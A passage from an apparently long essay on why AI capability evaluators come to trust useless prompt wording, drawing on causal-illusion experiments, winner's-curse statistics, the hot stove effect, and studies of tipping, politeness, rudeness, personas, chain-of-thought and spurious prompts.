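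Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, looked for superstitious learning in mergers of American banks. When managers rated their previous acquisitions as more successful, the next one tended to perform worse. That alone could be regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary results to follow unusually good ones. Zollo therefore put more weight on a second finding, that the relationship grew stronger as managers gained experience. He attributed this to confidence growing faster than competence, especially when it is hard to tell how well past deals went. The effect was weaker where the bank's experience was more varied and where its staff had systematically discussed and written down what they knew.

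Evaluators should find it easier to correct a mistaken belief than managers handling mergers, because evaluators get a score within hours or days, while the results of a merger are slow and ambiguous. The finding about written knowledge may carry over better. A template records what to do. If the team also records why each line is there and what result first supported it, later staff can check the reasons and the evidence.

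### Evaluators can run controls

Unlike an evaluator, who can run an ablation, a pigeon can't plan a session without its ritual to see whether the food still comes. This is the most important difference between them, and it should make superstitions among evaluators far easier to correct.

Being able to run a control does not prevent the illusion. Participants in the drug experiments could withhold the drug from any patient. Those studied by Torres and colleagues withheld it from about a third, but on average they still rated it as moderately effective. People's goals make a large difference. According to Matute and colleagues, people who try to produce as many good outcomes as possible act most of the time and develop the illusion. When people are told to find out whether the action works, and to act on about half of the trials, they judge correctly that it has no effect. Elicitation resembles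 the first task, because the evaluator's job is to get the highest score the model can achieve. A team therefore has to set aside some runs to test the prompt.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, gave 200 online participants 30 patients each, 70 percent of whom recovered whether or not they received the drug. Some participants read that their budget was generous and others that it was tight, though all of them could afford to treat every patient. Those told that their budget was generous treated more patients and believed more strongly in the drug. Extra sentences in a prompt also take little effort to add, which may strengthen evaluators' belief that they work.

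Paying people to be accurate did not reduce the illusion. Vinas and colleagues offered participants up to £2 for a correct rating, twice the basic fee, and telling them about the bonus before they saw the patients rather than after made no difference. Instructions on how to test a cause did reduce the illusion in the conditions that usually make it strong. This suggests that the high stakes of a dangerous capability evaluation won't protect evaluators from it unless they also have a method for testing their prompts.

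Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, explained to participants why medical trials need a control group. When participants chose whom to treat, the explanation worked largely by making them give the drug less often, so they saw more untreated patients. But they still believed the useless drug helped somewhat when 80 percent of patients recovered. Chow and colleagues note that the illusion also occurs when the outcome is a quantity rather than recovery or failure, which makes it more relevant to test scores.

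It is therefore safer to calculate the difference between two sets of runs than to judge by reading them. A second reader won't necessarily help. In one experiment that Matute and colleagues describe, participants who only watched another person's sequence of treatments and recoveries developed an equally strong illusion. If 200 transcripts all contain the same opening line, a colleague who reviews them has no transcripts without it for comparison, and neither does the person who wrote it.

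People who avoid an action because they think it does harm need the opposite remedy. They have many cases without the action and few with it, so they need to take it more often. The programmers who left examples out of their prompts because they feared the model would copy them could test their belief only by putting examples back in.

Prompt elicitation also differs from these experiments because the experimenters made sure that the drug did nothing, whereas the wording of a prompt often does change a score, as Chen and Qian found when they rephrased their tasks. An evaluator who believes that wording matters is right in general but may be wrong about a particular sentence. A useless line in a prompt is therefore harder to recognise than a useless drug, since there is no general reason to dismiss it.

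Believing in a useless prompt line can also lead people to undervalue something that works. Matute and colleagues report an experiment in which participants first tested a useless drug A, under conditions that led one group to believe in it strongly and another only weakly. Both groups then saw patients who received drug A together with a new drug B, which did help. The group with the stronger belief in A rated B as less effective, although both groups had seen the same evidence for it. An evaluation team could make the same mistake if it added a useful tool to a prompt that already contained a trusted but useless line. It might credit the line for the higher score, drop the tool to save money, and report a lower capability than the model has.

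## How noisy scores select useless prompts and discard useful ones

A team can come to trust a useless prompt even if it calculates every average correctly. Suppose evaluators write ten variants of a prompt, and the model's true success rate is 40 percent with every one. The team runs each variant on 40 tasks. The model will solve 16 on average with each variant, but the count will vary by chance. The standard error of each measured success rate is 7.7 percentage points, as before.

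The team will naturally keep the variant with the highest score. In ten independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected excess of the best score = 1.54 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 40) ≈ 12 points

The winning variant will solve about 21 tasks, a score of 52 percent. If the threshold of concern is 50 percent, at least one of the ten variants will reach it about three times in four. The excess grows with the number of variants, from 8 points with four variants (a multiplier of 1.03) to 14 points with 16 (a multiplier of 1.77). Longer tests reduce it. With 400 tasks per variant, the best of ten would score less than 4 points too high.

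The gain vanishes on fresh tasks because the winning prompt's true success rate is 40 percent, and the other 12 points of its 52 percent score were luck. Its luck on the next 40 tasks is independent of its luck on the first 40, so its expected score there is 40 percent. An attacker who copied the prompt would also succeed 40 percent of the time. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which examines the same problem in randomised experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small and the options are nearly tied. When one option is clearly better, the bias is small and correcting for it can make the estimate less accurate.

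*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that using the same data to choose a prompt and to report its performance biases the reported result, even though changing a prompt doesn't train the model on the test. Evaluators therefore keep separate development and test sets.

### Ten prompts on the same 40 tasks

The figure of 12 points assumes that each variant gets its own random set of tasks. In practice a team usually runs all ten on the same set, which shrinks the spread. Suppose half of all possible tasks are easy, and the model solves them 70 percent of the time, while the other half are hard and it solves them 10 percent of the time. The average is still 40 percent. If pᵢ is the success rate on task i, the variance per task splits into two parts:

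p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

0.24 = 0.15 + 0.09

The 0.09 comes from the mix of easy and hard tasks, which is the same for every variant, so only the 0.15 can make one variant score differently from another. The standard error is therefore √(0.15/40), or 6.1 points, and the best of ten variants should score about 9 points above the average variant instead of 12.

Testing every prompt on the same tasks makes the comparison between prompts fairer, but it doesn't make the reported score more accurate. If 24 of the 40 tasks happen to be easy, the expected score of every variant rises to 46 percent, and the winner's rises to about 56 percent. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks would not correct the inflated score or reveal that the prompt happens to suit only these 40 tasks.

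### What automated prompt searches select

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflated scores when Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. They then tested the results on 600 questions that hadn't been used for selection. The final selection scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In one 16-item setting, the model sorted bank customers' questions by topic, and its selection score rose by 12.5 points while its accuracy on the separate questions fell by 0.6 points.

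Scores can also exaggerate a real gain. GEPA, a published prompt optimiser that Hu and Tang tested with 16 items, reported an improvement of 38.8 points in classifying general questions, of which 19.2 were real. On the bank questions it reported 18.8 points, of which 1.2 were real.

How much of a winner's lead is real depends on how much the prompts truly differ. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of s, and noise adds a standard deviation of e, the expected real share of a prompt's lead over the average is

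real share = s² / (s² + e²)

If the ten variants' true rates differed by about 3 points (s = 3) and the noise remained at 7.7, the winner would appear to lead the average by almost 13 points but really lead by less than 2. The real share of its apparent lead would be 13 percent. Choosing it would still be better than choosing at random. In Hu and Tang's data with 16 items, the real share ranged from 1 to 51 percent.

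Noisy scores can also select harmful changes. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39 percent of further rewrites improved on the current version. A change that lowers the true score by one standard error of the comparison will still score higher than the current version about 16 percent of the time. When it does, its measured effect is too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, so it looks like a modest improvement.

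Demanding stronger evidence to guard against noise can also discard useful changes. When Hu and Tang tried this on the general questions, the rule that required a statistically significant improvement ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below the rule that kept whatever scored higher, because it rejected too many changes that worked.

### The hot stove effect

Suppose a technique truly raises the success rate from 40 to 50 percent. A team runs 20 tasks once with it and another 20 without it. On average, the team will see ten successes with the technique and eight without, but the difference has a standard deviation of about three tasks. The technique scores lower than the old prompt about 21 percent of the time and ties with it another 10 percent, so it looks no better in nearly a third of such trials. If the team then drops it, nobody will run it again, so the mistake will go uncorrected.

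*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. The paper shows that learners who repeat whatever succeeded become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky or novel ones. A new scaffold is often both risky and novel, since its results vary and its first version probably has bugs. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but it also keeps learners longer on options that really are bad.

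In a worked example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner twice tries an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average more than zero, the learner tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 2/12, or 0.17, because ten new results dilute it, while a first average of −1 recovers only to an expected −2/3 because just one does. Across many learners, the mean of the final averages is −0.14, and 59 percent of learners finish below zero, although all of them calculate their averages correctly. Even among ideal Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, most underestimate the option, though their beliefs are right on average.

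Elicitation has the same asymmetry. A useless prompt that wins the contest stays in use, and its average falls from 52 towards 40 as new results accumulate, whereas a rejected technique produces no new results. But the team may keep believing in the useless prompt, because they can blame the drop on harder tasks.

A false positive also makes later false negatives more likely, because new techniques are compared with an inflated score. Suppose the team recorded 21 out of 40 for the prompt that won by luck and now tests a technique with a true success rate of 50 percent on 40 tasks. The technique will fail to beat the recorded score 68 percent of the time. If the team reran the old prompt alongside it, the technique would fail to come out ahead only about 20 percent of the time. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, though they did not isolate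 its effect.

In *VHarness-SRSI*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) observed the hot stove effect in an automated search for better scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrote the software around a model that answers questions about videos, and the system scored each version on 450 questions. Later versions built on 77 percent of the candidates that beat the current best and on only 8 percent of the rest. Yet when the researchers tested some of the rejected candidates on unseen questions, 37 percent did better than the version they had lost to.

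In one run, a version that used more video frames scored ten questions lower. The search's notes then listed the number of frames as "MINED OUT", and no later version in that run used more than 16. In another run with the same settings, a similar version scored ten questions higher, and the search kept adding frames. Across 12 runs, those that added frames averaged 67.6 percent on unseen questions, compared with 64.9 percent for those that stayed near 16. Other differences between the runs may explain part of that gap.

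Lin and colleagues calculated that the search would lose a useful idea of this size 54 percent of the time. Using four times as many questions would reduce the risk to 40 percent, and reconsidering half of all rejected ideas would reduce it to 29 percent. That comparison overstates the benefit of reconsidering, because it counts every reconsidered idea as saved. If the second trial were as unreliable as the first, reconsidering half would reduce the risk only to about 46 percent. Retrying every rejected idea once would reduce it to about 34 percent, which is still lower than with four times as many questions, and would need fewer runs.

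### How many attempts a fair comparison needs

The number of attempts needed in each arm (with the step and without it) is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the step. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the step does nothing. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times in five. For a rise from 40 to 45 percent, n = 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530. Larger gains need far fewer attempts:

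| True gain over 40 percent | Attempts needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,530 |
| 10 points | 385 |
| 20 points | 95 |
| 30 points | 40 |

Many real evaluations are too small to reliably detect a small gain from an elicitation step. Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, has 40 tasks. Attempting each task once with the step and once without it is enough to reliably detect a gain of 30 points, but not 5. Even with the 500 software-repair tasks that Bjarnason and his co-authors used, detecting a gain of 5 points would take about three attempts per task with the step and three without it. A team with 40 tasks could detect the same gain by attempting each one 38 times with the step and 38 times without it, but the result would apply only to those 40 tasks. Testing ten separate prompt lines this way against a common baseline would take almost 17,000 attempts.

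Running both prompts on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Only tasks on which the two prompts get different results help show which is better, so the bracket in the formula becomes v, the variance of the difference on a single task. This is roughly the share of tasks on which the results differ. In Hu and Tang's experiments, v was between about 0.03 and 0.2, so 95 to 630 tasks would be enough to detect a gain of 5 points. In the example with easy and hard tasks, v is about 0.3 and the team would need around 940. Long agent tasks are noisy, so they probably require a number closer to 940.

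A small trial can still guide a choice. If two prompts take the same resources to run and one scores higher, using it is a better bet than choosing at random, which helps explain why the lenient rule did well in Hu and Tang's experiments. But the team goes wrong if it reports the winning score as the model's capability or treats the losing technique as disproved.

### When an untested habit pays

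Biologists have also asked when it makes sense to act on a connection that may not exist. Mills (2011), in *Evolutionary Reasons For Believing In Luck*, describes a model by Foster and Kokko in which a mouse hears a rustle and dives underground. The rustle may be a cat or only the wind, and the mouse can't tell which. If p is the probability that there is a cat, b the benefit of escaping one and c the cost of an interrupted meal, the mouse should dive when

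p × b > c

Suppose a mouse dives for cover at every rustle, and one rustle in fifty is a cat. Diving is the best policy available to the mouse as long as escaping is worth more than fifty interrupted meals. The mouse will still flee from the wind 49 times out of 50, and an observer who saw only those false alarms would mistake the habit for a superstition.

The inequality treats each decision as a single bet. Abbott and Sherratt, whose work Mills also describes, modelled an animal that repeatedly chooses between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one and learns from the results. In their model, someone who believes in a lucky charm will probably stop believing after carrying it often enough, but a doubter who has enough good luck while carrying it may start to believe.

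Killeen's 1978 pigeon experiment also suggested that superstition can come from incentives. As Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe it, a pigeon pecked at a lighted key, which went dark either because of a peck or on its own. The bird then chose between two other keys, one meaning in effect "I did it" and the other "I didn't do it". The pigeons were right 80 to 90 percent of the time, so they could usually tell whether they had caused the change. When Killeen gave more food for one correct answer than for the other, they chose that answer more often. This makes sense for an unsure bird, because if a correct "I did it" earns twice as much food, choosing it yields more on average whenever the chance of being responsible is above one third.

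The replication by Gomes-Ng and colleagues supports only part of this account. Their six pigeons could tell whether they had turned off a light, but their answers were close to chance after a delivery of food, which is what Skinner's birds received. Eating may have disrupted the birds' memory or drawn them away from the keys. The birds showed no general tendency to report that they had caused an event, only a preference for the right-hand key. Gomes-Ng and colleagues consider this somewhat inconsistent with the idea, which they associate with Foster and Kokko among others, that evolution predisposes animals to assume their actions have effects.

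People respond to unequal error costs even when nobody has misled them about the odds. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) had 670 participants guess whether a hidden state was red or blue. The state had a one in three chance of being red, and each person saw a private clue that was right 60 percent of the time. Both mistakes cost the same in some sessions, while in others wrongly guessing blue cost twice as much as wrongly guessing red. Doubling that cost raised the share of red guesses from 16.9 to 58.8 percent.

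Most of this shift is what a careful gambler would do. Guessing red has the lower expected cost when

probability of red > cost of a wrong red guess / (cost of a wrong red guess + cost of a wrong blue guess)

Guessing red is the better choice when the probability of red is above one half with equal costs, or above one third with the doubled cost. A red clue raises that probability from 33 to 43 percent, which is enough to justify a red guess only with the doubled cost. Someone who followed this rule would never guess red with equal costs and would guess it about 47 percent of the time with unequal ones. The participants guessed red somewhat more often than that in both conditions, but distorted beliefs weren't needed to produce such a large change in their guesses between conditions. Efferson and colleagues also reworded the payoffs to suggest that an unseen agent was handing out rewards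 and punishments, but this had no detectable effect.

When participants could see earlier guesses, some groups settled mostly on red and others mostly on blue, but only if the unequal costs had made the two options about equally attractive at the start. Two evaluation teams could likewise settle on different house prompts if the evidence barely favours one over the other.

An evaluator who keeps a doubtful line in a prompt may be hedging. Suppose the line has a 1 percent chance of revealing a dangerous capability that the test would otherwise miss, and the evaluator considers missing it 10,000 times as bad as the cost of the extra tokens. The expected benefit of keeping the line is then 100 times its cost, so the line should stay. An evaluator who mainly fears delaying a harmless model would place less value on catching the capability, and could reasonably drop the line on the same evidence.

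But with stakes this high, the inequality would justify almost any step, because it leaves out the work that the step displaces. Let p′ be the chance that this other work would reveal the danger. The habit pays only if

p × b > c + p′ × b

or, dividing by b,

p > p′ + c/b

As the stakes grow, c/b shrinks towards zero and the choice depends on whether p is larger than p′. Fear of missing a danger is a good reason to spend more on elicitation, but it doesn't favour an untested habit over the alternatives, since it makes both more valuable. Adding a single sentence to a prompt takes almost no time from other work, so it may pass this test. Spending a week polishing the wording, with a 2 percent chance of finding the danger, fails if the team could have spent that week on a new scaffold with a 10 percent chance.

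The evaluator also has to weigh the risk that the step hides a capability against its possible benefit. Adding another line to the prompt "just in case" assumes it is more likely to help than hurt, but most of the later rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments made performance worse.

Selection inflation is a poor safety margin, even though a score of 52 instead of 40 errs on the side of caution. The size of the error depends on how many prompts the team tried and how few tasks it had, not on how bad a miss would be. The inflated record also makes the team more likely to reject the next technique that works. A team that wants a safety margin can instead lower its threshold of concern by a stated amount.

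## Popular prompting tips put to the test

In early December 2023, an X user called thebes compared the length of ChatGPT's answers with and without a promise of money. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reports that answers were 6 percent longer than usual when thebes offered a $20 tip, 11 percent longer with a $200 tip, and 2 percent shorter when thebes ruled out a tip. The idea went viral, although the test was informal and longer answers are not necessarily better.

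A study from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI then included the promise of money in a list of 26 prompting principles. According to Search Engine Journal, the promise improved answers by 45 percent, and leaving out words like "please" improved them by 5 percent. The researchers tested each principle on 20 questions, comparing one response with the principle to one without it. If the percentages are shares of questions, dropping "please" improved the answer to one question out of 20. All 26 principles seemed to help, which is a reason to doubt the test, since such a long list probably contains a few useless ones.

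In February 2024 a blogger tested promises and threats by asking GPT-3.5 for stories exactly 200 characters long, 100 for each promise or threat. Offers of $500 and $100,000 brought the stories closer to the target, while an offer of $1,000 raised their average length. Promising world peace worked better than any sum of money. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a second test, GPT-4 wrote and graded one article for each of 100 combinations of promise and threat. The top-ranked prompt promised to make the model's mother proud and threatened it with losing its job, although both had done badly in the first test. Some combination would have ranked first even if the prompts had no effect, and the blogger called the results inconclusive.

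### "Please" against "I order you"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School ran a much larger test of courtesy, described in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions on which people with PhDs in the subject score 65 percent. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered every question 100 times with each prompt, at temperature zero.

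Across all the questions, "please" and "I order" did about equally well. The researchers counted how many questions each model got right in all 100 attempts, in at least 90 and in at least 51. GPT-4o tended to do better with "I order", but not significantly. Only one of the six comparisons between the two prompts was statistically significant: GPT-4o mini got a majority of attempts right on about 6 percent more of the questions with "please". Even that result is weak evidence, because the researchers made 18 comparisons among these two prompts and a third, plainer one. If the wording didn't matter, the chance of at least one result this strong would be roughly one in ten.

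The results were very different on individual questions. GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "please" on one question, and 63 points more often with "I order" on another.

This pattern can easily mislead anyone who checks only a few examples. Suppose a user tries both prompts on a question that the model answers correctly 80 percent of the time with "please" and 20 percent of the time with "I order". The user reruns the question ten times, and "please" does clearly better. A colleague who tests a different question finds just as clearly that commands work better. Each result is correct for the question tested, but neither holds for questions in general. Rerunning the same questions will only make both people more confident, and they would need to test more questions to discover the mistake. Even three questions may be too few, because if half of all sensitive questions favour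 each wording, three of them will all favour the same wording one time in four.

Meincke and colleagues published the ten largest gaps in each direction, chosen after seeing the results and with no correction for having looked at 198 questions. But 100 runs per question is enough to check whether chance could have produced them. If the wording made no difference, the gap on one question would have a standard error of at most

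√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 7 points

The largest of 198 such gaps would then typically be about 21 points, far below 61. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms by the number of questions, 17 of the 20 gaps remain significant. The other three are 22 or 23 points.

That calculation treats the 100 runs as independent. At temperature zero, runs differ only through small hardware effects, so runs made close together may agree more often. Even if the 100 runs were only as informative as 25 independent ones, the two largest gaps would still be significant after the correction. Most of the effects on single questions are therefore probably real, though selection will have exaggerated them a little.

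Politeness may not have caused these gaps, because the experiment compared one polite sentence with one commanding sentence, and the two differ in more than tone. Chen and Qian's result on rewording suggests that two equally polite sentences might produce similar gaps.

An evaluator can use this sensitivity when success is easy to check, as when an exploit either works or fails. Suppose a model solves a task 80 percent of the time with one wording and 20 percent with another, and nobody knows in advance which is better. Picking one wording at random and trying it twice produces at least one success 66 percent of the time on average. Trying each wording once does so 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 84 percent of the time. An attacker who varies the wording may therefore get more from the model than the average score of any one prompt would suggest.

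Telling the models how to format their answers had a clearer effect than courtesy. When Meincke and colleagues removed the formatting instruction, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini. The share answered correctly in most attempts barely changed. The instruction apparently made the models more consistent without helping them solve more questions.

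### Whether rudeness helps

Studies of rudeness seem to contradict each other. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and found that rude ones often made models perform worse. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found the opposite for GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 80.8 percent with very polite prompts to 84.8 percent with very rude ones. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) then tested three newer models and found mostly small losses from rudeness. A longer follow-up with the same main title as *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) repeated the original test and added more models and questions.

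The table compares the rudest and politest prompts in the English tests. It omits two more extreme tones, flattery and threats, from the follow-up.

| Study | Model | Questions | Rude minus polite, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 5,700 | −8.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 5,700 | −26.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5,700 | +0.7 |
| Dobariya and Kumar (2025) | GPT-4o | 50 | +4.0 |
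| Cai and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout | 1,446 | −1.4 to −0.3, by model and field |
| Dobariya and Kumar (2026) | GPT-4o | 50 | +0.4 |
| Dobariya and Kumar (2026) | GPT-4o | 570 | +0.2 |
| Dobariya and Kumar (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 50 | +2.0 |
| Dobariya and Kumar (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 570 | −5.6 |
| Dobariya and Kumar (2026) | GPT-5-nano | 570 | −2.3 |

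The result in favour of rudeness rests on 50 questions, so a gap of 4 points is two questions. If only two questions changed, both from wrong to right, that could easily be chance: two questions that were each equally likely to change in either direction would change in the same direction half the time. Dobariya and Kumar nevertheless found the gap highly significant, because they tested it across ten reruns of the same 50 questions, which doesn't account for variation from the choice of questions.

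Even on the original questions, the gap had shrunk to 0.4 points when Dobariya and Kumar ran them again in February 2026. Neutral prompts, which had scored in the middle the first time, now scored lowest. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, but if so, the advice to be rude no longer applied to it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is an even clearer example of why reruns are not enough. It gave the same answers every time, so reruns would have revealed no noise. On the 50 questions, it scored 92 percent with very rude prompts and 84 percent with neutral ones, so an evaluator with only that set would have chosen the very rude prompts. On the 570 questions, however, it scored 3.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, a statistically significant difference.

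Easy questions can also hide an effect. GPT-5-nano got more than 99 percent of the 50 questions right regardless of tone. On the 570 harder questions, it scored 82.4 percent with neutral prompts and 71.2 percent when the prompts threatened it with destruction. The same threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 points. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may switch a model between modes of reasoning, but they call this explanation speculative.

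The age of the models and the strength of the insult probably explain the large losses in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Sampling error can't explain losses that large, since the experiment's 5,700 questions give a standard error of less than one point. Its rudest prompt called the model a "scumbag", whereas the very rude prompts in the later studies were milder, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Without the rudest prompt, GPT-3.5's scores varied by only about 3 points.

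Llama 2 scored 28.4 percent with that prompt, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The version without fine-tuning lost only 3.5 points between the politest and rudest prompts. In another of Yin and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned model tended to refuse when insulted, so refusals may account for much of the fine-tuned model's drop. An evaluator who counted refusals as wrong answers would underestimate what the model knew.

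Scores also did not rise or fall steadily with politeness. GPT-4 had its lowest score, 73.9 percent, with the third-rudest prompt and its highest, 79.1 percent, with the prompt one level more polite. With so many questions, a 5-point difference is unlikely to be luck. The exact wording seems to have mattered more than the level of politeness.

Cai and colleagues found that very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in five, but never by more than 3.2 points. Of all 54 comparisons they made between tones within single subjects, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. The consistent direction suggests that very rude prompts slightly lower scores, but the four significant results, which were in philosophy and law, are weak evidence for a rule about tone in those subjects.

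### Expert personas

A persona prompt tells the model who it is, like the sentence about the world-class security expert. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles with four families of models on 2,410 factual questions. Adding a persona did not improve performance, and the effect of each role could be largely random. By luck alone, the best of 162 equally good roles could score up to about 2.7 percentage points above the average on 2,410 questions, or about 21 points above it on a 40-task test.

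A later study, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), found more favourable results for expert personas. It tested nine models on 27 sets of questions in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the sets. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37 percent of the sets and getting worse on none when the prompt matched a fairly specific expert to each question. But with very narrow experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22 percent of the sets, twice as many as it improved on.

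Irrelevant details could do more damage than the expert label did good. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered some scores by almost 30 points. The researchers deliberately looked for the worst name or colour in each case, which exaggerates the typical harm, but a drop that large is well beyond chance on sets of at least 200 questions. (Irrelevant text can also raise scores.)

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also reviewed 21 earlier papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI's models. Some had no comparison without a persona, so they could show that one persona beat another but not that using a persona helped.

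The effect also depends on the task. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found a gain on tasks that depend on alignment (how well the model keeps to the behaviour its developers intend) and a loss on tasks that require recalling knowledge. *Expert Personas* also found that, for a model trained to reason at length, an expert persona did more harm than a random one. An evaluator testing what a model knows about dangerous pathogens therefore has a reason to run the test without an expert persona.

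### "Think step by step"

Telling a model to think step by step, unlike promising it money, had a substantial effect at first. Early language models tended to answer straight away. In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that models did better on reasoning problems if the prompt included worked examples, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima and colleagues then found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so it can use intermediate results that it has written out.

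In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this benefit remains. They gave about 1,300 school mathematics problems to three models of similar size. Llama-3.1-8B is a general model that sometimes still answers first and justifies the answer afterwards. Mathstral-7B was trained for mathematics and writes out its reasoning without being told to. Qwen2.5-7B also does well on reasoning tests.

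| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with worked examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |

The sentence added 14 points for Llama but only about 2 for the other two, which is barely distinguishable from chance with 1,300 problems. Worked examples still helped Llama, but they lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues think that examples written by people distract a model like Mathstral, because it has to imitate their style and format while solving the problem. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that worked examples no longer help recent strong models in mathematics, but attributes this to the models mostly ignoring them. That would explain why the examples don't help, but not why Mathstral's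 score fell.

None of these three models has a separate reasoning stage. Newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, are trained to work through a problem before they answer, so they already do this without being told to "think step by step." The Decoder reports that OpenAI told users to avoid that instruction with these models. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI also warned in its documentation for o1, the first o-series model, that some established techniques may not help and "can sometimes hinder" performance.

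Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has changed its advice in a similar way. One guide, on getting a model to reason in its visible answer, recommends "Think step-by-step" as a basic prompt. For extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons before answering, Anthropic says a general instruction to think deeply often works better than prescribed steps. A developer's advice is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but this advice agrees with the trend in Pushkin and colleagues' results.

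A leftover "think step by step" instruction probably does little harm. An old template with worked examples is riskier because it could make a capable model look weaker than it is. Pushkin and colleagues point out that developers still use such examples when reporting new models' scores, and that a new technique will look better than it is if researchers compare it with a baseline that the examples have lowered.

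Some of the loss can come from the software that reads the answers. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen appeared to solve only 3 percent of the problems. The software was looking for the final number after a row of hash signs, as in the example, but the model rarely wrote it that way. When the researchers instead asked the model to state its final answer as a single number, it scored 86.9 percent.

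## Irrelevant prompts that do change scores

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that would make no sense as advice to a person, unlike courtesy, expert personas or "think step by step". One of the best prompts they found casts the model as an archivist who burns each question until a single charred symbol survives. With prompts from this search, Qwen3.5-27B solved an average of 92 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83 percent when told to think step by step.

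### How the search works

The search needs the model's answers but no access to its weights. It has five steps:

1. A language model writes 24 candidate prompts. Its instructions forbid any reference to the task and encourage rituals, sealed rooms and other strange scenery, but each prompt must still ask for a direct answer on a final line.
2. Software rejects prompts that contain forbidden words. For mathematics, these include "equation", "calculate" and "number".
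3. The target model answers a batch of training questions with each remaining prompt.
4. The five best prompts serve as seeds for 24 new ones, which the software filters and scores in the same way. This happens three times, each time with fresh questions plus a sample of old ones.
5. The best prompts from all rounds compete on separate validation questions, and the researchers measure the winner on test questions that the search never used.

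Batorski and colleagues ran the search for four models on seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. They compared the results with those from PromptWizard, an optimiser that is given information about the task, and from seven standard prompts. The table gives average scores in percent. The last part of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

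| Model | Irrelevant prompts | PromptWizard | "Step by step" | Best standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 37.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 59.8 | 60.1 |

Only the largest model clearly did better with the irrelevant prompts than with any others. The smallest model scored about a point lower with them than with step-by-step prompting. The standard prompts are also a weak comparison because nobody tuned them, whereas each search selected from up to 96 candidates.

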